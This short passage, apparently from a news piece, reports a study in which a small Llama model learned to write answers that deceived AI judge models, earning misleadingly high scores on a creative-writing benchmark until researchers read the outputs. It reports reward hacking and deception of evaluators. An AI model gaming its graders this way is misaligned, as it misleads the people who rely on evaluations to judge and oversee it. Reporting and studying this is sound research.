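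But the high scores were misleading. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to write answers that deceived gpt-oss-120b and also GPT-4.1. On a public creative-writing benchmark, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models. The stronger judge's scores did not reveal the deception, and Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered it only when they examined the answers.
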